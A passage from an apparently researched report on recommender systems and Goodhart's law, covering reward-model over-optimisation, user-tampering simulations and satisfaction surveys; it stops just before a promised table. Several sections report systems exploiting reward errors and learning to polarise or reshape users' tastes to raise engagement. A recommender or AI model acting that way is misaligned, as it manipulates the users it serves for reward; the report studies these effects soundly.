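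The other side effect involved content farms, accounts that mostly clip and repost other people's videos. Without a filter after the ranking, OneRec showed considerably more of these videos than the old system had. The engineers cut the reward for them whenever their share exceeded a set limit, which reduced their exposure by 9.59% without hurting watch time. This fix depended on somebody noticing the problem and having a label for such videos.

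Deng and colleagues found that increasing the share of training data used for DPO from 1% to 5% brought little further gain in the first version of OneRec. This result can't reveal over-optimisation, because they used the same reward model for training and for scoring the test results.

### Anchors and negatives

The usual protection against over-optimisation in language models is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that it stops a model from drifting towards the weaknesses of an imperfect reward. If r is the reward and τ the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution gives each output a probability proportional to

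π_ref · exp(r/τ)

Suppose a reward model gives every video a score of 1, except for one that it wrongly scores at 2. The reference model would recommend that video 0.1% of the time. Training with τ = 1 raises its share to only 0.3%. A lower τ optimizes harder for the same scoring error, raising the share to 13% at τ = 0.2 and 96% at τ = 0.1.

An anchor limits the harm a bad reward can do by limiting the effect of any reward, so the penalty also holds back videos that deserve their high scores. If the video that scored 2 were an excellent documentary that the old system had neglected, a strong penalty would still keep it at 0.3%.

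Recommender researchers have tended to loosen the penalty. Tan and colleagues tried four strengths from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and found that weaker penalties generally worked better, though the weakest could be counterproductive. They settled on 0.001 and also updated the reference model during training. OneRec's engineers dropped the penalty and instead trained the model at the same time to imitate real sessions, after discarding the half with the shortest viewing. This keeps the model near what people have watched, but that constraint is itself based on engagement.

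Another remedy is to take negatives from the current model. On the Industrial dataset, NDCG@10 was 0.1082 for S-DPO with random negatives, 0.1139 for SPRec with negatives from an earlier copy, and 0.1220 for ReRe with exact match and negatives from the current model. ReRe also used a different loss and trained for longer, so its higher score can't be attributed to the negatives alone. A cleaner comparison within ReRe changed only how the model produced its 16 titles. NDCG@10 was 0.1220 when all the titles had to be different and 0.1044 with ordinary sampling, which often repeats titles.

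ReRe's ranking reward also has the usual risk of hard negatives, since the title it penalises most may be one the customer would have liked.

### What an exact match verifies

The remedy that has attracted the most interest replaces reward models with verifiable rewards, which software can check against a fact. The idea comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer or run a test. Wang and colleagues point out that such rewards are narrow even in these fields, because a model can guess the right answer and then invent the reasoning.

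Software can check a recommendation only by whether it matches the log of what the user did. Suppose a woman bought paint and then a cheap roller, which fell apart on the first wall. A model that suggests that roller after the paint gets a reward of 1, but it gets 0 if it suggests a better roller that she had never come across.

This worry applies to the Amazon data, which comes from customer reviews. The reviews include star ratings, which are some direct evidence of satisfaction. Tan and colleagues describe filtering by activity and date but mention no filter by rating, so a toy that a customer gave one star apparently counts as a correct answer, just like a toy given five.

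The exact-match reward stayed in line with accuracy, but that agreement couldn't have revealed a divergence from user satisfaction, because both measure only how well the model predicts the next logged item. The reward is 1 when the model produces that item in training, and NDCG@10 is high when the model ranks it near the top in testing. Their agreement does show that the model didn't overfit and that no faulty reward model distorted training.

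Exploiting a reward model's errors is bad on any definition of what users want, so exact match is still useful because it prevents this. In the chain of proxies from satisfaction to the final score, it makes the step from recorded behaviour to the model's training reliable, but the step from satisfaction to behaviour remains as uncertain as before.

Tang and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train a system for a live online shop. Like OneRec, the system writes each item as three codes, from broad category to fine detail, and it earns partial credit for each code that matches the log. Because matches are still rare, a second copy of the model, which is given the user's later clicks and purchases, guides the first copy at each step. In live tests, the share of users who went on to buy rose by 1.6% to 4.4% and the value of sales by 2.8% to 6.8% over the previous version. The new version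 differed in several ways, so the reward may not account for all of these gains. A purchase is probably better evidence of value than a click, but people also buy things they regret or return.

Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the earlier reward model "susceptible to reward hacking" and adds a reward based on user behavior. The new reward compares how long a user played each video with how long they played earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos in a batch by this measure get +1, any video the user marked as disliked gets −1, and the rest get 0. Comparing videos of similar length removes much of the advantage that long videos have when a system counts seconds watched.

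The report says rewards of this kind avoid reward hacking because user feedback directly reflects real preferences. It says the engineers chose play time because it is plentiful and closely correlated with the company's most important metrics, time in the app and seven-day lifetime. They then compared the two rewards, and a combination of them, in live tests on the main app.

| Reward | Time in app | Watch time | Likes | Follows | Comments |
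|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.27% | +0.54% | +6.6% | +7.3% | +15.5% |
| Actual behaviour | +0.30% | +0.61% | +2.4% | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Both | +0.28% | +0.12% | +7.0% | +8.5% | +8.8% |

The reward based on actual behaviour did slightly better on time, which is what it measures. The reward model produced far more likes, follows and comments. Real users wrote these comments, so the reward model can't simply have been wrong about what users would do. The table doesn't show whether the 15.5% increase in comments reflects livelier conversation or more arguments.

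A team could check for over-optimisation against satisfaction as Tan and colleagues checked for it against the log. The team would save the model at several points during training, give each version to a random group of users, and ask them whether their sessions had been worth the time. If the answers got worse while the reward kept rising, the team would know when to stop training. None of these recommender studies reports such a test.

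## When the ranking changes users and creators

The report has so far treated users and posts as fixed, but on a real platform the feed influences what people get used to, who keeps coming back and what creators choose to make. As users and posts change, a proxy that used to work may stop working.

### Raising watch time by another route

Suppose a video service has no autoplay, so people choose every video they watch. In surveys, people who watch ten minutes more than average rate their evening 0.2 stars higher, because finding good videos increases both watch time and enjoyment. The service then adds autoplay, and average watch time rises by fifteen minutes. If the extra minutes come from videos that nobody chose, ratings may not change at all, even though extrapolating from the earlier surveys would give a rise of 0.3 stars.

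This is the causal type of Goodhart's law. Watch time used to indicate satisfaction because good videos raised both, but autoplay raises watch time without making the videos better. Unlike the extremal type, this can happen at ordinary values, such as fifteen minutes of viewing. More surveys from before the change wouldn't have revealed the problem, because no videos started by themselves then. The team would have to turn autoplay on for a random group of users and ask them how satisfied they were.

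El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a general form of this problem. Deploying an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, so a good score on old logs shows only how well it would serve users as they were before deployment.

### A user who gets used to the feed

To illustrate this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have been shown. Each item is a single number, which could stand for how sensational a video is. The user's own taste is 0.2, but at any moment their taste is

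(α · 0.2 + sum of the items seen so far) / (α + number of items seen)

where a large α means that the user's taste is slow to change. After each item, the user says whether they would like the next one to be higher or lower, and the algorithm moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The team has to choose the size of the steps. It does so by testing on a simulated user with α = 50, but the real user has α = 5.

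After ten items at 0.6, the team's simulated user would have a taste of 0.27 and the real user 0.47. The real user's requests therefore reflect the algorithm's past recommendations much more than the team assumes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 step sizes. Scores in the team's test had a correlation of 0.8 with scores for the real user, but the step size that did best in the test scored only 986 with the real user, while the best available step size scored 56,539.

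That collapse is due in large part to the scoring rule. Each of the 100 items scores 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is its distance from the user's taste at that moment. An exact hit scores 100,000 and a miss by 0.1 scores about 100, so tiny differences in the recommendations can cause large differences in the total. Even the best total is lower than the score for a single exact hit. The rule also measures distance from the user's current taste, although the paper describes satisfaction as closeness to the user's original taste. A feed could therefore score well by shifting the user's taste toward its recommendations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example suggests that feedback makes the risk hard to exclude, but isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

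### Users who are easier to predict

The algorithm in that simulation has no incentive to change the user and does so only as a side effect. But when a system is rewarded for results over many sessions, changing the user can raise its reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Suppose a news app has 50 football fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 80% of the time, and 50 readers with varied interests, whose clicks it predicts correctly 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 60%. If half of the varied readers leave, accuracy rises to 67%, even though the predictions for the remaining users are no better. The app could also raise its accuracy by turning varied readers into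 football fans.

Engineers can try to prevent this by training a system to maximize only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably this works using a simple game. In each round, a program picks one of two actions, and one adds half a point to the current round's score but takes a full point off the next. A program that maximizes only the current round's score should always take the half point. Ordinary training did produce programs that did this.

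The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that gave up the half point did better over time, so they spread, although each copy was still learning only from its immediate reward. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely. Q-learning, another common method, had the same problem in three of five runs even without a population.

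They also built a toy news recommender with two effects taken from research on social media. Seeing an article on a topic makes a user more interested in that topic, and users who like what they see at the top visit more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders picked up the effect.

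Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves the copies between separate groups of users at every step. If a copy changes its users in a way that lowers reward now but raises it later, the later reward goes to the next copy assigned to those users. This worked well in the simple game, but not in the news recommender.

The result matters for platforms that choose settings by running long tests on real users. Meta's automatic search for good settings on Explore can take more than a month, and Kuaishou judges new versions of its models partly by how many days people return within a week. A model trained only on immediate responses could still come to change users if the company keeps whichever version looks best after weeks of use. The simulation shows that this kind of selection can change users, but nobody has shown that it does on these platforms.

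### Polarising users in order to please them

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems rewarded directly for long-term engagement. A recommendation can change a user's interests, which affect what the user clicks later, and those clicks increase the system's reward. Any system that learns from long-term engagement can therefore learn to increase its reward by changing users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, and say it occurs if the system ever recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's interests.

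Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has three news sources (left, centre and right) and five users. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user and gets a point for each click. One user, on the "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. Whenever users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on research that found people can become more polarised when they see opposing views on social media, but they stress that it is a great simplification.

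Showing this user only left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks if their tastes never changed. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the user to the 75% limit. Those eight would earn 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 articles would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The trained system behaved much like this. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended what the centrist already liked, since it couldn't change that user's tastes. It behaved the same way with users it hadn't been trained on.

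A much simpler system earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that tampering isn't needed for good results. However, the comparison is imperfect because the random third contains about three articles from the opposing side, so the simpler system also polarises users a little by accident.

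Kasirzadeh and Evans see no quick fix for recommender systems that change users' interests. One idea is to reward the system according to a model of the user's original interests, which removes the benefit of changing them. But someone who developed an interest in politics on their own would then keep getting a feed based on their old interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models instead, though they haven't tested this. The models that represent creators or society could plan far ahead, while the one that represents the user would consider only the present.

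### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change what people want. They train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to infer users' preferences and how those preferences change. They then run the new recommender on simulated users who behave as the network predicts.

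To decide whether a change is a problem, they compare the user's new tastes with two alternatives. One is the tastes the user started with. The other is the tastes the user would have developed with a feed of random items, which Carroll and colleagues use to approximate having no recommender at all. Their penalised system gets a reward for each chosen item equal to

value by current tastes + value by original tastes + value by random-feed tastes

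They tested this on simulated users who tend to adopt tastes that the feed will satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can score higher by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows the average totals when the systems could train on these users directly.

| System | Value by current tastes | By original tastes | By random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
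| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty scored highest when judged by users' current tastes. Judged by the tastes they had started with, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it cut the value by current tastes from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a loss of about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight. By comparison, Kuaishou's engineers count a 1% rise in time spent as a success.

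The test also can't show that the penalised system is better for users, because it was scored on the same three measures it was trained on. The method also depends on the network that stands in for users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the unpenalised long-term system on simulated users, the network estimated the system's combined score on the three measures at 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. The network still ranked the systems in the right order, but a team that relied on it would have thought the worst system was twice as good as it was.

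All three studies use simulated users, and in each, the researchers built in the effect that the system exploited. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would manipulate people, and that nobody has yet measured how much this happens in practice. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use such an effect if it exists, but they don't measure how strong it is in real people.

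### Is learning to like jazz a problem?

A penalty on changes in taste can count against changes that hardly anyone would object to, such as coming to love jazz after a music service plays you a jazz record. Suppose a listener now values a jazz album at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.1 when they joined and at 0.2 after a year of random music. They value a pop album at 0.6 on all three measures. The penalised reward adds the three values, giving the jazz album 1.2 and the pop album 1.8, so the service keeps playing pop even though the listener now prefers jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe changes can be complete.

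Krueger and colleagues want a system to have no incentive to change people's tastes. They don't want it to keep those tastes fixed, since tastes also change through good arguments and evidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering in a similar way, by whether the system made a recommendation because of its effect on the user's interests.

This criterion separates a service that plays jazz because the listener will probably enjoy it tonight from one that plays it to turn the listener into a jazz fan, because jazz fans skip fewer tracks. But it would also rule out a service that, like a good music teacher, starts with difficult records because the listener will love them in a year. Removing the incentive to change users also doesn't remove the harm. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-term system had no such incentive, but it still pushed users in the same direction as the long-term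 system, though not as far.

Another test is whether the person approves of the change, given their meta-preferences (their preferences about what to want), but it is hard to decide when to ask them. Someone who has never heard much jazz can't say beforehand whether they would like to love it, and someone who has spent a year watching angry political videos may sincerely approve of the person they have become.

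The clearest cases don't depend on settling this question. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender shows a left-wing user articles they dislike, whereas the jazz listener enjoyed the record. It chooses those articles because they will make the user more partisan and therefore easier to please. Few people would agree to that in advance, and the user gets nothing from it that a better choice of articles couldn't have provided.

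### Creators who write for the formula

Creators react to a ranking more deliberately than users do, since their income or influence may depend on it. When they raise the proxy for their own purposes, this is the adversarial type of Goodhart's law. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a competition in which creators can put effort into quality, which users like, or into gaming, such as misleading headlines and needless outrage, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but gaming takes less effort.

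In a simple version with identical users, the formulas are

engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = 1 + quality − gaming

In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, a post that took no effort is worth 1 unit to a user. Users ignore posts they expect to have negative utility, so creators can't rely only on gaming, such as clickbait. A post with no quality can contain at most 1 unit of gaming before users ignore it, while a post with a quality of 1 can contain 2. Better posts can therefore include more clickbait without losing users, and competition pushes creators to use it. In the model, quality and gaming provably rise together whenever users are identical and gaming takes effort.

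The researchers looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated how angry each post's author seemed in their feeds. Angrier posts had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The researchers treat anger as gaming and likes as quality. This is a weak test because likes are a form of engagement, and an angry post may get likes for its anger.

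The table compares ways to rank under this model when two creators compete. Each creator gains 1 from being shown and loses 1 for each unit of quality they produce.

| What the feed ranks by | Average quality seen | Average utility for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, when gaming is free | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, when gaming costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random order) | 0 | 1 |
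| Quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When a feed is in random order, creators gain nothing from improving their posts or adding clickbait, so they do neither, and each post is worth 1 to the user. When the feed ranks by engagement and clickbait takes no effort to add, creators improve their posts but then add clickbait until the posts are barely worth reading. Users end up worse off than with a random feed. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds for any group of identical users, as long as posts made without effort have some value to them.

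The model makes the random feed look better than it would on a real platform, because it assumes that all users want the same thing. Real users would mostly see random posts in languages they don't read or about hobbies they don't share. The result also depends on users being alike in how much gaming they tolerate. In examples that Immorlica and colleagues constructed with two kinds of user, ranking by engagement did better than random when the two kinds were fairly similar and worse when they were far apart.

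Oddly, the second row of the table shows that quality falls when gaming takes more effort. Creators still have to game to compete, so they put less effort into the posts themselves. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their formulas, as Twitter did, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't necessarily leave users more satisfied. In this example, making gaming effortless raises average quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but removes the little utility that users had.

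Ranking by quality would be best for users, but no platform can observe quality directly. Approximating that ranking might be worthwhile even for a company that cares only about engagement. If users differ widely in how much gaming they tolerate, each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, though this never happens when users are identical.

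### Choosing weights that creators will study

A platform that ranks by several kinds of behaviour can at least decide which to trust most. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, examine three properties of a behaviour that a designer might consider: how well it indicates that the user would value the item on reflection, how noisy the predictions of it are, and how hard it is for creators to manipulate.

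In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed. If creators do nothing to manipulate the ranking, the weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to

(how much more often the user does this with the better item) / (variance of the predictions)

Suppose sharing is a better sign of value than liking, so the two items differ by 0.6 on shares and 0.4 on likes. But shares are rare, so predictions of them have a variance of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for likes. Dividing the difference by the variance gives 2 for shares and 4 for likes, so likes should get twice the weight even though each one is a weaker sign of what the user values.

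When creators can manipulate user behaviour, they put more effort into faking behaviours that have a high weight or are easy to fake. If shares are four times as hard to fake as likes, each creator puts eight times as much effort into faking likes. Yet the best weights for the user don't change, because both creators face the same difficulty and the same possible gain, so their efforts are equal and cancel out. Only the creators lose, because either would fall behind if it stopped alone. For their sake, the platform should put more weight on behaviours that are hard to fake.

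Creators waste the most effort when the predictions are moderately noisy. They waste little when the predictions are so noisy that the order is mostly luck, or when there is so little noise that the better item wins anyway.

Immorlica and colleagues find that gaming can ruin a feed for its users. Milli and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they assume gaming has a different effect. In their model, manipulation changes the ranking but not the quality of the item, as when a creator asks viewers to press a button at the end of a video. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, gaming makes the item itself worse, as when a headline promises something the article doesn't contain. Real creators do both, and they differ in skill, so their efforts won't cancel exactly.

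Milli and colleagues then tested their formula using data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction shows that someone valued a link, and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". For each month in 2017, they set the weights using the previous month's data, then ranked the links with at least 100,000 views. Their weights delivered more value by this measure than Facebook's weights or weights that ignored noise. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula wasn't designed to achieve either.

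This is encouraging, but the creators in the test didn't know about the new weights. In 2017, Facebook gave "love", "angry" and every other emoji reaction the same weight, which was higher than the weight of an ordinary like. The new weights were highest for "love" and "wow". If Facebook had adopted them, publishers would have had a reason to seek those two reactions in particular, and "love" might have become a worse sign of value.

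### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known case of creators responding to a change of weights comes from Facebook. When it introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each five times the weight of a like. According to leaked documents that Milli and colleagues cite, the company found in its own research that the high weight on "angry" led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

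In 2018, Facebook changed its weights again as part of a move to a new metric it called "meaningful social interactions". Jonah Peretti, then head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned the company that the change was helping divisive posts to spread and so encouraging people to produce them. A leaked document described research in the European Union, where political parties felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative" in their posts. According to the document, this was leading them towards more extreme policy positions.

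Facebook said it had made the change to favour conversations between friends and family. When the documents became public in 2021, it added that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't answer the parties' complaint about what they felt they had to post. But the complaint is only their own account, and a party that has decided to attack its opponents has good reason to blame an algorithm. Stronger evidence would come from comparing what parties posted before and after the change with what they said in places that Facebook doesn't rank, such as leaflets and speeches.

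In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how ranking affects what people post. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs, and their results are mixed. But ranking also shows people who post what will spread, and so gradually changes what there is to read. Clementson calls it a "selection environment". On this view, a feed could barely change its readers' opinions over a few months and still seriously damage the supply of information.

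The usual experiments would miss harm that ranking causes by changing what creators post. If researchers give half of their volunteers a chronological feed, both halves still read posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranked feed promotes. Any resulting harm reaches both groups, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

When a platform tests a new ranking formula on a small share of users, it learns little about how creators will respond. Suppose a company raises the weight on comments for 1% of its users. Creators still reach the other 99% through the old formula, so they have almost no reason to change what they make, and the test only shows how the new formula ranks posts made for the old one. Once the company launches the formula for everyone, creators start writing posts that attract comments. Milli and colleagues note that testing creators' reactions directly is difficult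 because such experiments can interfere with the tests a platform is already running on users. Creators also compete for the same places in the feed, so a change that helps creators in the test group affects those in the comparison group.

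## Ways to measure satisfaction and their flaws

To find out whether its ranking has drifted from what users want, a platform needs a measure of satisfaction other than the behaviour it ranks by. The obvious way to get one is to ask users how satisfied they are.

### Asking about one video

Kuaishou and Facebook both put a one-question survey in their short-video feeds, but the questions differ. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's survey, and a 2026 Meta post about Reels describes Facebook's.

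| | Kuaishou | Facebook Reels |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" |
| Answers | Satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain | A scale from 1 to 5 |
| Who sees it | Some of the people who have watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point | People in randomly chosen viewing sessions |
| Amount of data | About 0.5% of views get the question, and fewer than 2% of those get an answer | Thousands of answers a day; Meta's post gives no response rate |

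Meta's post also gives the question as "How well does this video match your interests?" Either of Meta's wordings can get a different answer from Kuaishou's. A keen cyclist may say that a dull video about gear ratios matches her interests very well but didn't satisfy her. She may then be delighted by a video of an octopus opening a jar, although she has no particular interest in octopuses. Kuaishou's wording is closer to satisfaction as users judge it. But both surveys cover only a single video, and someone can be satisfied with each of 80 clips and still wish she had stopped after 20.

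Smaller differences in wording also affect survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several participants had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers. Several also said that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, partly because being worth someone's time is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding", so four of its five options are favourable. Without a scale like this, a survey may identify bad videos but barely distinguish decent ones from excellent ones.

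Kuaishou's two percentages multiply to less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a person who watches 100 videos a day would answer about once every 100 days. Asking more often would annoy people. In LinkedIn's A/B tests of its own surveys, business measures fell temporarily among users who received surveys, but the effect went away if the company left enough time between them.

Even so, survey answers can show how poorly a platform has inferred its users' interests. Before Meta used surveys, it relied on rules of thumb. When it compared these with survey answers, it found that their precision was 48.3%, so users agreed with fewer than half of the matches. The rules found 45.4% of the videos that users said matched (their recall) and classified 59.5% of all videos correctly (their accuracy). Together, these figures imply that users called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match,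 so a video picked by the rules was only about nine percentage points more likely to match than a surveyed video picked at random. Predicting "no match" every time would have been correct for about 61% of videos, slightly more than Meta's rules achieved. All these numbers depend on where Meta drew the line when it turned the five-point answers into yes or no.

*CLEAR* (2026) suggests some reasons why guesses about users' interests fail. It describes a recommender that shows people a readable list of the interests it has inferred and lets them reject any that are wrong. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without being personally interested, and another 29% were interests they no longer had.

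### Who answers, and who never gets the question

The people who answer a survey may feel differently from those who ignore it. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, an account of surveys at LinkedIn, give a formula for the resulting error, which is known as non-response bias. If r is the share of people who answer, the survey overstates the true average by

(1 − r) · (average among those who answer − average among those who don't)

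Suppose 2% of Kuaishou's users answer a satisfaction survey, and 70% of them are satisfied, but only 50% of those who don't answer are. The survey result would be 70%, while the true figure for all users would be 50.4%. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires would reduce the random error but not this bias.

About 0.6% of the members LinkedIn surveyed about its mobile app responded. LinkedIn asked how likely they were to recommend the app, from 0 to 10, and calculated a score by subtracting the percentage who answered 0 to 6 from the percentage who answered 9 or 10. In the United States, 0.96% of active job seekers responded, compared with 0.16% of other members, and the job seekers' score was 22 points higher. If half of the members surveyed were active job seekers, they would give six out of seven answers, and the overall score would be about 8 points higher than if both groups had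 responded at the same rate.

The usual correction is reweighting, which gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. LinkedIn grouped members by how actively they used the site and whether they were looking for a job, then weighted each group by its share of the membership. This lowered the score by about 6.5 points in the United States and 11 in Germany, but by less than one point in India.

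TikTok gives more weight to survey answers from people who are less likely to respond. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts each person's probability of answering a survey, based partly on how many they have answered before. Each answer then counts in proportion to one divided by that probability, so an answer from someone with a 4% chance of responding counts 25 times and one from someone with a 1% chance counts 100 times.

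Both methods assume that people who look alike in the data feel alike, whether or not they answer. If two job seekers are equally active but one is fed up with the app, and this makes her more likely to answer, weighting by job-seeking or activity won't correct the resulting bias. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias remains, and that finding out would require another way to reach the people who didn't respond.

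Reweighting also can't correct for careless answers. Yu and colleagues note that some people may respond at random. If 30% of answers are random, any real difference between two feeds will look 30% smaller than it is.

Kuaishou loses further information by surveying only people who have watched a video for 7 seconds or reached its halfway point. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that people would have seen enough to judge, which is reasonable. But people skip many videos because they can already tell they don't want them, and the survey leaves these out.

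Surveying people only about the videos they watched can make a worse feed look better. Suppose one version of a feed shows someone 100 videos. She skips 40 almost at once, watches the other 60 and is satisfied with 48, so the survey score is 80%. Another version shows her 100 videos, of which she skips 20, watches 80 and is satisfied with 60. Its score is only 75%, even though it gave her 12 more satisfying videos. To compare the versions properly, the team would have to count the skipped videos as well, or survey people about some of them.

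Platforms also survey users about the app as a whole or about their last session. Session surveys could detect when someone regrets an evening spent watching 80 clips, even if each clip was satisfying. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. These surveys miss anyone who was so dissatisfied that they never came back.

Most ranking changes hardly affect how people answer surveys about the whole app. When Facebook moved to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, one test found that the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". If the results don't change, a team can't tell whether its new ranking had no effect on satisfaction or an effect too small to detect.

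### Whether people come back

Platforms can record retention for every user, including those who ignore surveys, at no extra expense. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, 2024), a study with Kuaishou, treats retention as an overall estimate of users' satisfaction at the end of a session. This assumes that people return to what they like, but they may also return because they got a notification, because their friends use the app, or because they habitually open it on the train.

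In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tried to link people's reasons for returning to the platform with particular videos. Their survey asked people how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. It appeared at random after videos in the feed, including ones people had skipped, and showed the video again so they could check what the question was about. The researchers reweighted the answers using details such as age, region and activity.

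The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they ran two other surveys under the same conditions. One asked whether the video was worth the user's time, and the other asked how well it matched their interests.

The researchers then trained a model to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline version used no survey answers, only the person's activity on the same day and over the past 28 days, along with details about the person and the video. The table shows what each survey added to this baseline. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

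| Information used | Correct predictions | AUC | AUC for people with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

A single answer about one video is surprisingly useful, especially when the platform knows little about the user. The question about returning best predicts who returns, which is less surprising.

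The row for "worth your time" is more revealing, because that question comes closest to asking about satisfaction, yet its answers added nothing. People may answer it carelessly, or whether someone opens an app the next day may have little to do with whether one video was worth watching. If the second explanation is right, next-day return is a poor measure of satisfaction, and the survey that predicts it best isn't necessarily the best survey.

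The results don't settle whether returning reflects value or habit. The model already had data on how often each person had used the app, so the answers must add something that past use doesn't show. That could be how much someone valued the video or a habit too new to appear in the records. Bakhshi and colleagues write that their results cover next-day return and a 14-day experiment, and don't establish any longer-run value to users.

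Even if a company wants only retention, a short test can lead it to choose the wrong ranking. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed several quality signals, including its demotion of clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

Long-run retention is probably a better measure of value, because people have had time to notice that a feed isn't worth it and leave. But retention can also fall when a feed serves its users well. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a student putting off revision for an important exam. Almost anything on the platform is worth less to that student than studying, so the best feed would be easy to close, and providing it would lower the platform's retention.

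Pinterest uses a more specific kind of return, which is whether people go back to something they saved, such as a recipe (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025, *Save, Revisit, Retain*). On the day after saving an item, 19.5% of users scrolled past it in their own collection and 7.7% tapped on it. Tapping on a saved recipe is better evidence that the user values it than opening the app is, since few people tap on one by accident or out of boredom. Users who went back sooner were also active on more days over the following month, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this may only mean that active users return to everything sooner, and that notifications can also bring people back.

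### Offline scores that point the wrong way

Offline scores are calculated from old logs and can mislead even about engagement. Kuaishou found that EMER increased interactions in offline tests but reduced them in live use. To remedy this, He and colleagues divided the predicted chance of an interaction by the predicted watch time. They also used this ratio as a new offline metric, called interaction probability per unit time.

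The results show that the two metrics would have guided the team differently. The offline figures below measure how well each ranking agrees with predicted likes and follows. A random order would score 0.5, and perfect agreement would score 1. The live figures are changes from the old formula.

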